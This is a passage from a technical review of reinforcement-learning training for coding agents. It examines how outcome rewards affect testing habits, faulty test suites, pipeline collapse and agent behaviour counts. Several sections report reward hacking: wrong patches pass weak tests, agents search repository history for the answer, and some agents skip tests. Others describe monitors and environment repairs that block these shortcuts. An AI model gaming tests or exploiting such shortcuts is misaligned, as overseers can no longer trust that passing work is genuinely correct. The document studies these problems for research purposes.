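At a success rate of 5%, increasing the group size from eight to 32 raises the share of groups with mixed results (both passes and failures) from 34% to about 80%. Larger groups also make training less dependent on a single lucky pass. About 40% of the mixed groups of 32 contain exactly one pass, compared with 83% of the mixed groups of eight.

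To limit the narrowing, Pu and colleagues use each batch of rollouts for only one update and add a small KL penalty. They also give every token the same weight, so that the formula doesn't favour short successful rollouts. They leave out rollouts that failed because of a server fault, since a pass/fail reward would penalise the agent for the fault. Before they stabilised their servers, otherwise similar runs levelled off near 47% on AppWorld. Comparable recipes later reached 73 to 74%, a bigger gain than from any single change to the algorithm they tested.

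The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks for 90 updates, with 32 rollouts of each task per update. A rollout earned 1 only if every test passed. On the standard test tasks, the success rate rose from 32.4% to 83.2%. Pu and colleagues then retrained the model six times, changing one part of the recipe each time. The table gives results with the smaller interaction budget that they used in training:

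| Version | Tasks solved | Final token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 79.5% | 0.217 |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7% | 0.194 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | 0.140 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% | 0.093 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | 0.038 |
| 8 rollouts per group | 63.1% | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | 0.036 |

Entropy fell to about 0.04 in two of these runs, although they used the same reward as the full recipe. This is good evidence that a pass/fail reward doesn't make entropy collapse inevitable. The effect of each setting is less certain, because each version had only one training run. The runs with groups of eight also had a quarter as many rollouts in total, and making two updates per batch halves the data used for each update. Pu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

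The version with partial credit still based that credit only on the final tests, so it doesn't test a process reward. A reward for reproducing the bug or testing an edit could have a different effect.

The researchers also applied their approach to software repair, training Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks from SWE-rebench, another collection of real GitHub issues. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. The share it solved at least once in four attempts also rose, from 43.8% to 58.0%, so the gain went beyond greater consistency on tasks it could already solve.

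This run added a penalty of 0.2 for a rollout that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch. The reward still depended only on how the rollout ended, but an agent that ran out of time while testing scored lower than one that immediately submitted a wrong patch. A rule like this could discourage long checks. Pu and colleagues don't report how often the agent ran tests, so we can't tell whether this one did.

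### A pipeline that keeps its gains

A pipeline can look sound early in training and fail later. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a simple test for this in *Arctic-SWE*. They train a model for a long time on a small set of solvable tasks and see whether it masters them. They chose 160 R2E-Gym tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had solved at least once in four attempts. A sound pipeline should bring the success rate close to 100% and keep it there. Several of the authors work at the data company Snowflake and are reporting on their own system.

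Liu and colleagues first tried two public training recipes, which they adapted to their own model and tasks. Both reached a success rate of about 70% before declining. The Prime-RL recipe, which generates new rollouts while the trainer is still updating the model, collapsed by the eleventh pass over the tasks. The SkyRL recipe, which pauses training while it generates rollouts, fell to 36% in one sharp drop and recovered within two updates. During the drop, the share of rollouts in which the agent submitted its work fell from 96% to 61%. The original developers might have tuned the recipes better.

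The paper uses a small model to explain why such losses matter. Suppose each update gains a fraction $g$ of the unsolved tasks and loses a fraction $d$ of the solved ones. The success rate then levels off at:

$$q^* = \frac{g}{g+d}$$

For example, with gains of 10% and losses of 2%, it can't rise above 83%, however long training lasts. Liu and colleagues argue that a larger dataset wouldn't remove this ceiling, although that assumes the rates of gain and loss stay similar on the new data.

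They then repaired the pipeline in stages:

| Pipeline | Result on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public Prime-RL recipe | About 70%, then collapse |
| Reward only for valid, submitted rollouts | 74.5%, then collapse from the 42nd pass |
| Added check of the model's raw output | Around 80%, without collapse |
| Added fixes to the underlying system | 95.8% over passes 200 to 230 |

When a model writes a malformed command, a harness may return a hint and let the rollout continue. If the final patch passes, training reinforces the malformed command too. The first repair was a harness rule that ended a rollout with a score of 0 when the model wrote a malformed command. Some malformed commands still went undetected because the software that reads the model's output silently corrected them, so the second repair checked the output before any correction.

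The system fixes dealt with less visible faults. The trainer and the software that generated rollouts assigned slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and some rollouts continued from calculations that an older version of the model had made. Work was also spread unevenly, with 186 requests on one of the six engines that generated rollouts and eight on others. Slow rollouts held up their whole groups, and the trainer discarded about 27 rollouts per update because they were out of date. Distributing the work better reduced that to fewer than one. The Prime-RL recipe still collapsed with all these fixes in place.

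Discarding late groups could also bias training against careful work. Reproducing a bug and running tests take time, so groups with careful rollouts may be more likely to finish late. Liu and colleagues don't test this, but it is one way a fault outside the reward could affect the agent's habits.

With the full recipe, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks, using the original issues and tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0% after 340 updates and stayed near 60% from update 200 to 440. In a separate summary, Snowflake reports that length penalties raised the early peak but then caused one run to fall from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates. This supports the earlier concern about step penalties, although the drop alone doesn't show that the agent was checking its work less.

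The 62.0% comes from a single training run, and the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the best checkpoint. The prompt also asks the agent to run a relevant test before it submits, so the prompt may partly explain any testing that remained after training. A rollout's score also depended on more than the patch, because a correct patch with a malformed command earned 0.

The successful recipes also differ. DeepSWE and *Arctic-SWE* leave out the KL penalty, but Pu and colleagues lost 7 points when they removed it. They suggest that the penalty matters most when training repeatedly returns to the same few tasks. Compact filtering worked for DeepSWE but failed for Song and colleagues. Because the same setting can help in one pipeline and hurt in another, it is too easy to blame any collapse on the pipeline afterwards. The argument is convincing when researchers change a setting, keep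 the reward fixed and show that the collapse disappears.

### Tests that mislabel patches

Even a stable pipeline depends on the tests that supply its reward. If the tests accept a wrong patch (a false positive), an agent that never noticed its mistake gets full credit. An agent that carefully did what the issue asked can also get nothing, because tests sometimes reject correct patches (false negatives).

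Both errors reduce the reward for checking. Let $s$ be the share of patches that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong patches the tests accept, and $r$ the share of correct patches they reject. The pass rate is:

$$P(\text{pass}) = s(1-r) + (1-s)f$$

If checking raises $s$ by some amount, the pass rate rises by that amount times $1-r-f$. Suppose the tests accept 25% of wrong patches and reject 20% of correct ones. A 6-point benefit then shrinks to 3.3 points, and detecting it in the logs would take about 3,500 rollouts of each kind, compared with 960 under perfect tests. This assumes that the errors affect checked and unchecked patches equally. If the tests miss exactly the mistakes that a check would catch, the benefit disappears from the reward.

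One issue in SWE-rebench is a request for the Amaranth library to rename its `EnumMeta` class to `EnumType`, as Python has done. The tests only check that the new name exists, so a patch that adds it as an alias without renaming the class passes all 20 of them.

Liu and colleagues searched 17,861 tasks from three public collections for tests that accept wrong patches. All the tasks had passed the usual validation, which requires the tests to fail on the original code and pass after the reference fix. A language model then tried to write plausible but wrong patches and ran the tests on them. For 5,351 tasks, or 30%, it produced a wrong patch that passed.

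The share of hackable tasks depends heavily on how capable the attacking model is. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and called a task hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on some input. The hackable share was 22.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker and averaged 57.8% over three runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

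Neither figure measures how often an ordinary agent earns a reward for a wrong fix. The attackers were trying to write bad patches, and they could see part of the reference fix. Many of the differences also appeared only on inputs not mentioned in the issue. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when only differences on inputs stated in the issue were counted.

Rajan also examined successful rollouts from two public training sets. A model that reviewed the patches and the results of running them judged 6.9% of 873 patches for SWE-smith tasks to be wrong, and 5.4% of 485 for R2E-Gym tasks. Counting every patch that either this model or a second one judged wrong raises the SWE-smith figure to 10.5%.

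False negatives may be even more common. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, another collection of GitHub tasks. They used two families of language models to look for tests that required something neither the issue nor the repository revealed. They counted a suspected error only if the tests rejected an actual alternative patch that followed the issue. By this standard, 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks judged (55%) had a test that rejected correct fixes. However, the models judged whether the alternatives were reasonable, and the researchers checked only a sample themselves.

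In one task from the Python library Moto, the test required a second function that wasn't in the issue description. Of 40 training rollouts, 30 resolved the issue as written and scored 0. The only rollout that earned a reward did more than the issue described. Reproducing the bug and testing the fix wouldn't have helped an agent, since no check could reveal the missing requirement. If those checks had also used up the budget, the agent would have been better off skipping them.

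Tests that reject correct fixes are more common in tasks that look very hard. In the original training sample, 74% of the tasks that the base model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This may partly explain why Together AI saw little improvement when it trained on SWE-Gym, where often no attempt solved a task. Developers who see a success rate of zero may conclude that the agent needs a denser reward when the actual problem is a faulty test.

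Zhang and colleagues also found that 26.1% of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests on their audited tasks were wrong. That false-positive rate is well above those in Rajan's training sets, but the two studies used different tasks, models and ways of confirming an error.

### What better tests change

To find out whether these errors affect training, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set. They matched the audited and original sets for difficulty. They then tested the models on 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks:

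| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points over training on the original ones. These gains are modest compared with the variation between runs, but they appear on both benchmarks. Replacing the never-solved tasks did not have the same effect. The flawed tasks among them rarely provided any training signal because nearly every rollout failed. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved did more damage, accounting for about a fifth of the groups that influenced the original model's training.

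The difference also grew over time. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the models trained on the original data peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by update 80. Those trained on audited data finished at 53.0%. Both groups were trained with the same kind of pass/fail reward, but a developer who saw only the runs on the original data might have blamed the reward for the decline.

The extra tests in the last row were meant to catch wrong patches that the original tests accepted. They caught about a quarter of these patches, but the scores did not detectably improve. In two runs, models trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than models trained without them. This counts somewhat against the claim that stronger tests teach agents to work more carefully.

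Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from stronger tests. They trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with stronger tests. The model with stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other never got above 55.5% in 350 updates. By update 250, the model with stronger tests had reached a perfect score on 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other model. Some of the other model's perfect scores therefore came from patches that didn't fix the bug.

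The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues selected tasks with weak tests and strengthened the tests for all of them. Zhang and colleagues added tests to 143 of 512 tasks, but they ran each version three times, while the result from *Arctic-SWE* rests on one run per version. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so an agent that had learned to avoid such mistakes might not score higher.

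### Closing shortcuts

An agent can also skip its checks because it has found the answer elsewhere. If the repository's history or the internet contains the developers' fix, the agent doesn't need to reproduce the bug. Snowflake reports a training run that left the history in place. The share of rollouts in which the agent searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 updates. The pass/fail reward taught the agent this habit, but the habit depended on a gap in the environment that the training team could close.

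*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each training rollout for signs that the agent obtained the answer by a route outside normal debugging, and penalises rollouts that match. Another model periodically reviews new rollouts and adds recurring shortcuts to the list the monitor checks for. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks solved without a flagged shortcut was 60.5% with the monitor and 40.2% without it. The share solved with a flagged shortcut was 0.6% with the monitor and 28.6% without it.

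Without the monitor, the agent passed the tests on 68.8% of tasks, counting both legitimate solutions and shortcuts. With the monitor, the pass rate was 61.1%, so the agent that solved more tasks legitimately would have looked worse if judged by test results alone. This comparison depends on the monitor, because an undetected shortcut counts as a legitimate success.

The monitor scores conduct as well as the result, and the Qwen Team itself calls it "process-aware", so it is poor evidence that an outcome reward needs no process term. Lu, Mao and colleagues avoid this problem in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) by repairing the test environment during training and leaving all rewards unchanged.

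When a detector flags a passing rollout for signs of exploiting a defect, another model proposes a repair. The trainer adopts it only if the task stays the same, the shortcut no longer passes and known good solutions still do. Shortcuts made up 0.06% of rollouts over a whole training run with repairs, compared with 36.9% without protection. On 120 new tasks, agents trained with repairs solved 46.7% at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% for agents trained without them and 38.3% for agents penalised for the rollouts that the detector flagged.

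This result strongly supports the view that developers should fix the environment first. However, the experiment made shortcuts unusually likely, because Lu and colleagues had first fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter model on 11,000 rollouts, 3,000 of which demonstrated shortcuts. The benefit might be smaller for a model that rarely tries shortcuts.

### Verification as a task of its own

Instead of rewarding every check or only the final patch, a trainer could give the agent a separate task of writing a test. The agent would receive a reward of 1 if the test fails on the original code and passes on the reference fix. A test that always passes would earn 0, which removes the incentive to perform empty checks. This is still an outcome reward, but it is based on the quality of the check.

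Rajan's results suggest that models have plenty to learn about testing. A model wrote tests meant to block wrong patches, and 61.9% of those tests failed on the reference fix. Another model judged which tests would work. Rajan could check 61 of its favourable verdicts by running the tests, and 30 were wrong. Running the tests is therefore a much safer basis for the reward than a model's opinion of them.

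Rajan did not train a model on this signal, and it would have its own weaknesses. If a reference fix departs from the issue, a sound test might fail on it. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases Rajan examined, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did. An agent might also learn to write excellent tests when asked and still submit its repairs untested. A trainer would have to count the agent's checks in ordinary repair tasks after training to show that the skill carries over.

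### Careful passes and lucky passes

These improvements to the pipeline and patch tests don't let the trainer distinguish a careful pass from a lucky one, because even perfect tests score only the patch. Compact filtering removes successes from unfinished rollouts, but an agent that guesses correctly and submits immediately still gets the full reward.

Defenders of outcome rewards can argue, consistent with Wen and colleagues' result, that agents can learn to check their work even if some unchecked rollouts pass by luck, as long as checked rollouts pass more often on average. More rollouts make the difference easier to learn. If checked rollouts pass 36% of the time and unchecked ones 30%, and half of each group is checked, the checked half would have more passes in about 57% of groups of 32, compared with 42% of groups of eight. Better tests also help because fewer wrong guesses pass.

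The reply works only if the agent still checks its work sometimes and the tests fail patches with the mistakes those checks would catch. The audits give reason to doubt the second condition, since many tests accept wrong patches.

Liu and colleagues ran training twice on identical tasks, changing only whether the tests were weak or strong. Counting how often each agent reproduced the bug and tested its edits would show whether stronger tests lead to more checking or only to better patches.

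## What agents do before and after training

Training a coding agent only on test results doesn't always make it check its work less. Measuring the effect requires counts of the same behavior early and late in training, which most experiments lack. For example, Wu and colleagues counted test runs only after training.

Results from four groups allow some comparison over time. Two groups found that their agents read and tested more as training went on. A third found that its agent took fewer steps and seemed to choose better tests. The fourth found that the number of test runs fell by 45%.

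### More reading, but little reproduction

Du and colleagues, whose OpenHands run supplied the starting figures given earlier, report the most detailed counts. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 tasks for three passes, with eight rollouts per task, using GSPO and a pass/fail reward. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%.

The table compares the first 420 rollouts of the run with the last 420:

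| Behaviour | First 420 | Last 420 |
|---|---|---|
| Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Ran the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduced the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solved the task, among rollouts with a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

Reading changed the most. The number of files explored before the first edit doubled, while turns per rollout rose by 78%, from 46.6 to 83.1, so reading increased slightly more than longer rollouts alone would explain. By the end of training, the agent reread at least one of its edited files in nearly every rollout. Rereading is a weak check because it can miss errors that only show up when the code runs. In the DeepChem task, it might reveal a misplaced line, but it wouldn't reveal that the dataset's reported row count was still ten.

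The agent already commonly ran the test suite before training, and running it became more common with training. The figure records only whether the agent ran the suite at all, not when or how often. In a parallel run with Claude Code as the harness, the agent also called the test suite more often as training went on, so the increase isn't specific to OpenHands.

The agent rarely reproduced the failure before editing, even late in training. It did so in 28 of the first 420 rollouts and 47 of the last 420. This small increase is uncertain. If the rollouts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points, compared with a rise of 4.5. But a single training batch contained 512 rollouts of 64 tasks, so each set of 420 may cover only about 50 or 60 tasks. Some bugs are much easier to reproduce than others, and the mix of tasks may have differed between the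 two sets.

The low starting rate may partly explain the slow growth. In the simple model described earlier, the push towards a useful habit is proportional to $c(1-c)$, which is about 0.06 for a habit found in 6.7% of rollouts and 0.19 for one found in 73.6%. If reproducing the bug and rereading the edit were equally useful, training would initially push about three times as strongly towards rereading as towards reproducing.

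Du and colleagues also sorted the agent's 500 validation attempts by how they failed, at the start and end of training. Attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 32 to 15, which fits the increase in reading, though the comparison doesn't show that more reading caused the drop. Attempts that edited the right file without fixing the issue fell from 131 to 109. The longer rollouts also had a downside, as attempts that used up their budget in a repetitive loop rose from 8 to 27.

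### More varied checks after the last edit

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar changes with a different kind of task. Their pipeline removes a working feature from an open-source codebase, and the agent has to rebuild it. These tasks have no bug to reproduce, so the study provides no evidence about that step. The researchers, most of them at Xiaomi, trained the company's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 of these tasks, using GRPO with a pass/fail reward and 32 rollouts per task.

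They measured exploration as the number of distinct read and search requests before the first edit. For verification, they counted distinct commands that checked the code after the last edit, such as project tests, inline checks and temporary test programs. They compared early and late rollouts in training, then did the same on three benchmarks that weren't part of it:

| Tasks | Reads and searches before the first edit | Distinct checks after the last edit | Turns |
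|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 27.2 → 40.1 | 2.03 → 2.53 | not stated |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.1 → 35.5 | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench | 55.7 → 83.6 | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 11.9 → 16.8 | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

Exploration rose by 41% to 54% in every row. The count ignores repeated requests, so the agent couldn't have raised it by reopening the same lines. Verification rose less, by 6% to 30%. Ye and colleagues give no margin of error for these counts, and the increase in verification on ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds a whole program, is too small to interpret without one.

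The verification count resets after every edit and counts a repeated command once, so an agent that tests after each of five edits can get the same score as one that tests only at the end. The total number of test runs could have fallen while this count rose. On SWE-bench Pro, the average late in training was still below one, so the agent must have ended some rollouts without any check after its last edit.

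The experiment's conditions favoured careful work. Before training, a reviewing agent compared sample solutions with the test results, and the researchers rejected tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions or failed correct ones. They also kept only tasks that a strong model sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

### Fewer steps need not mean fewer checks

After training, an agent can solve more tasks in fewer steps. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* reports that the median number of steps fell from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE (a benchmark unrelated to the agent of the same name) and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. The share of DeepSWE tasks solved rose from 26.5% to 43.4% in the researchers' own runs.

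The model was Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. The reward was the share of target tests that passed, or zero if the agent broke any existing test. It depended only on the final result, but the penalty gave the agent a strong reason to check whether its patch had broken anything.

The researchers found that both models tested often in their rollouts but chose different tests. One task required default parameter values to work in both anonymous and named functions. The untrained model wrote a solution that handled only anonymous functions and tested only those, so its own tests passed but the hidden tests failed. The trained model first tested the named-function example from the specification, then anonymous functions, parameter lists spread over several lines, and other variants.

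On another task, the agent had to write a decompressor for the Zstandard format without access to an existing Zstandard program. The trained model first wrote a compressor to generate test files, then checked that its decompressor restored the originals.

These cases show how testing can improve while rollouts get shorter. But the researchers mainly chose tasks that only the trained model had solved, so we can't tell from these cases how often testing improved. The researchers also work at Surge AI, whose task collections supplied the training data.

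An agent can take fewer steps after training and still make as many checks as before, or more. Suppose 15 of an agent's 150 steps are checks, and training removes 52 steps of failed commands and repeated searches. The agent still makes 15 checks, which are now 15% of its steps instead of 10%. On ProgramBench, the agent that Ye and colleagues trained used 21% fewer turns but made 50% more reads and searches before its first edit.

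An agent can also combine several steps into one, for example by replacing six commands with a single script that tests six cases. It might also move some of its work into its reasoning, which a count of commands doesn't include. At the start of training, 36% of the fragments Ye and colleagues sampled from the agent's code had already appeared in its reasoning, and by the end 63% had. Drafting code this way may help an agent catch some mistakes before it makes an edit, but the measure doesn't show whether it does.

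*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) provides a clearer example. Its agent submits programs that carry a mathematical proof of their correctness, and proof-checking software accepts or rejects each one, so every submission is also a check. Training shortened the episodes, and on one set of tasks the average response fell from about 3,950 to 1,300 tokens. Yet the agent gave up less often after a rejection. It did so in at least 9% of cases early in training and almost never late in training. In three of the four runs, more first submissions also succeeded, which saved steps without removing a check.

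### A training run in which testing fell

Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, report the opposite change. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,058 R2E-Gym tasks with GRPO, a pass/fail reward and eight rollouts per task. The agent went through the tasks twice. The researchers counted test runs per rollout during the first ten updates of each pass, in this run and two related ones:

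| Training run | First pass | Second pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| GRPO with written repair hints | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
| Hints plus new tools and reminders | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

Each average in the first row covers 3,680 rollouts, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the drop of 1.29 test runs. The decline also doesn't appear to be peculiar to that run. Testing fell by almost the same proportion in the second row's run, where a second model wrote a short explanation of a suitable repair strategy for each assisted task.

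The third row is harder to interpret because the harness changed during the first pass. It gained a tool for running checks and a reminder that appeared when the agent had prepared a patch without testing its latest edit. Testing still fell, so a lack of suitable tools can't fully explain the decline. But the harness also began reminding the agent to narrow its investigation once 30 of its 60 turns remained. This may have discouraged some tests, and a later version of the reminder told the agent that focused tests were still useful.

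In the plain GRPO run, testing fell while the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.2% before training to 47.8% after it. However, the researchers counted tests in training rollouts, which allowed 60 turns, and measured the score in rollouts that allowed 150. The agent may have tested more when it had more turns.

The average also doesn't show whether the agent skipped tests or repeated them less. Suppose 60 of 100 rollouts included tests at first, and those 60 averaged 4.8 test runs each. If 80 of 100 later included tests, with two runs each, the average across all rollouts would fall from about 2.9 to 1.6 even though fewer rollouts skipped tests. This would be an improvement for an agent like the one Song and colleagues trained, which at first got stuck in cycles of writing and revising tests.

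Agents probably did skip some tests. In describing the third run, Tang and colleagues mention an agent that skips tests before submitting its patch, but they don't state how often this happened. To fix this, they made the tool that prepares the patch run related tests automatically, so the agent no longer had to choose to run them.

This is direct evidence that a checking step can become less frequent under an outcome reward, but it covers only test runs. Tang and colleagues didn't count how many files the agent read before editing or how often it reproduced the bug, so the result doesn't show a general loss of careful habits. They also say their figures don't establish why testing fell.

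### Why the results might differ

The training runs differ in several ways at once:

| Source | Starting model and score | Algorithm | Limit per training rollout | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified | GSPO | 200,000 tokens | More reading, and more rollouts with tests |
| Ye and colleagues | MiMo-V2.5, 35.0% on their own validation tasks | GRPO | 516,096 tokens and 500 turns | More reading, and more varied final checks |
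| *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* | Kimi K2.7 Code, 60.1% on SWE-bench Pro | GSPO | 262,144 tokens | Fewer steps, apparently broader tests |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified | GRPO | 65,536 tokens and 60 turns | 45% fewer test runs |

Part of the disagreement may come from what each group counted. Du and colleagues counted rollouts with at least one run of the test suite, Ye and colleagues counted distinct final checks, and Tang and colleagues counted every test run. An agent that stopped repeating the same test could score higher on the first two measures and lower on the third.

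All four groups were also studying their own methods, and none reports repeating its main training run. Three present the change in behaviour as a benefit of their system. Tang and colleagues instead had an incentive to report a decline in testing, because it helped justify changing the harness during training.

The choice of algorithm doesn't explain the split, because Ye and colleagues also used GRPO with a pass/fail reward. Familiarity with the tasks might reduce an agent's need for tests, but it is a weak explanation because testing became more common as Du and colleagues went through their tasks three times. The share of uniform groups was also similar, at about 59% over Tang and colleagues' plain GRPO run and rising from 44.7% to 51.4% in the OpenHands run.

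Test quality could matter more. Ye and colleagues removed tasks with faulty tests, and experts wrote the tasks for *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Tang and colleagues used R2E-Gym, where 5.4% of the passing patches were wrong, according to Rajan's review. That error rate seems too low to explain a 45% drop by itself, unless the tests mostly missed the mistakes that the agent's own checks would have caught.

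The starting model may also have contributed. A smaller model is more likely to misread an issue and test for the wrong behaviour. Its tests would then raise its success rate less, so the reward would do less to preserve the habit of writing them.

The most striking difference is the budget. Rollouts in the plain GRPO run averaged 52 turns out of a maximum of 60, so many must have ended at or near the limit. Late rollouts in the OpenHands run averaged about 90,900 tokens, more than the whole context Tang and colleagues allowed.

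How training handles rollouts that reach the limit could then affect whether the agent learns to test. Tang and colleagues exclude these rollouts from updates. In an earlier illustration, excluding unfinished rollouts restored the advantage of checking, but that illustration was based on the average attempt. The result can be different for an agent that has a promising patch and little time left.

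Suppose the patch has an 80% chance of being correct and the group's average reward is 0.40. If the agent submits at once, its expected advantage is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, because Tang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation. Now suppose testing first would raise the chance to 85%, but the agent would run out of turns 20% of the time. Those rollouts contribute nothing, so the average contribution is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.40) = 0.36. The update therefore favours submitting without a test, even though testing makes the patch more likely to be correct.

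Du and colleagues instead let rollouts that reach the turn or token limit keep their test result. In the same situation, an agent that reaches the limit still has a patch with an 80% chance of passing. The expected advantage of testing first becomes 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.44, so the update makes testing first more likely.

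## Whether checking helps agents fix bugs

If testing a patch doesn't make it more likely to pass, an agent that stops testing saves effort without doing worse on the measure used in training. The 45% drop in test runs that Tang and colleagues found might then be an efficiency gain.

Checking can raise the chance that a patch passes the hidden tests, prevent regressions (damage to existing features) that those tests miss, and leave evidence that helps a human review the patch. A pass/fail reward counts only the first benefit, and most research measures only that one too.

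Some studies compare rollouts in which the agent chose to check its work with rollouts in which it didn't, and the correlations they report are weak and inconsistent. Other studies change the agent's instructions or information. In those, telling agents to write more or fewer tests made little measurable difference, but giving them a good test made a large one.

### Correlations between checking and success

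Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified from 126 combinations of a model and a harness. Within each combination, they measured whether rollouts with a certain pattern succeeded more often than rollouts without it. Two of their seven patterns are checking steps, and a third is included here for comparison:

| Pattern | Combinations compared | More success with the pattern | Less success with the pattern | Average association |
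|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explored before the first edit | 40 | 26 | 12 | +0.026 |
| Tested after an edit | 86 | 50 | 33 | +0.017 |
| Short rollout | 103 | 93 | 8 | +0.153 |

The last column is a correlation, which can range from −1 to +1. If agents tested after an edit in half of all rollouts and half of all rollouts succeeded, a value of 0.017 would mean that rollouts with such testing succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often than those without it. Exploration before editing has only 40 valid comparisons, mainly because many agents did it in almost every rollout.

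Testing after an edit went with more success in 50 combinations and less in 33. This doesn't show that testing helps some agents and harms others, because agents may test more on hard tasks. The following illustration has 100 rollouts on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones, and testing raises success by 6 points on both:

| Tasks | Rollouts with tests | Success with tests | Rollouts without tests | Success without tests |
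|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 76% | 60 | 70% |
| Hard | 80 | 26% | 20 | 20% |
| All | 120 | 42.7% | 80 | 57.5% |

Across all tasks, testing appears to lower success by about 15 points, because two thirds of the tested rollouts are on hard tasks.

Difficulty probably also explains much of the strong result for short rollouts. An easy bug takes fewer steps to fix, so short rollouts would succeed more often even if stopping early did not improve the patch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the conflicting directions in their data.

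The results in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The study covered 3,000 rollouts by six models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness. When an agent wrote new test files, it ran them an average of 6.45 times on tasks it failed and 4.82 times on tasks it solved. The extra runs probably didn't cause the failures, since a struggling agent has more reason to keep testing.

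Comparing several attempts by the same agent at the same task would remove differences in task difficulty. It wouldn't remove all the bias, since the agent might still test mainly when it is unsure of its patch.

The harness is another confounder, because its instructions, tools and step limits can affect both testing and success. For example, a harness that recommends testing might also have a better file editor. Ma and colleagues avoid part of this problem by making each comparison within one combination of model and harness, but they can't tell which feature of a harness makes results differ between combinations. They also describe the tests as fully visible in this benchmark setting, which could have reduced the agents' need to run their own.

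Comparisons between models are even less informative about testing. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file on 2.4% of the tasks in Chen and colleagues' data and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote one on 83.6% and solved 74.4%. These figures show that a model can do well without writing test files, but not whether it would do better with them.

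Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analyzed 143,209 rollouts from 125 agent configurations. They compared 60 pairs that used the same harness and had solve rates within one point of each other. In every pair, the agents differed measurably in at least one of three habits: how many actions they took, how much of their work was exploration, and how often they ran formal tests.

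Random variation doesn't explain these differences. Of the 60 pairs, 58 differed on at least three of six measures, which included those habits. When the researchers compared two halves of the same agent's rollouts, that happened less than 1% of the time. Equal solve rates are therefore a poor guide to how often two agents test. They also don't show that testing is useless, because one agent might need its tests to make up for weaker coding. Badertdinov and Golubev didn't estimate the effect of testing on success.

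### Telling agents to write more or fewer tests

Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions and compared each model with itself on the same 500 tasks. They told two models to write at least one new test file per task, and told two others not to write any new test files or scripts. The table shows how many tasks each model solved, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in percentage points:

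| Model | New instruction | Tasks where the agent started or stopped as told | Solved before | Solved after | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
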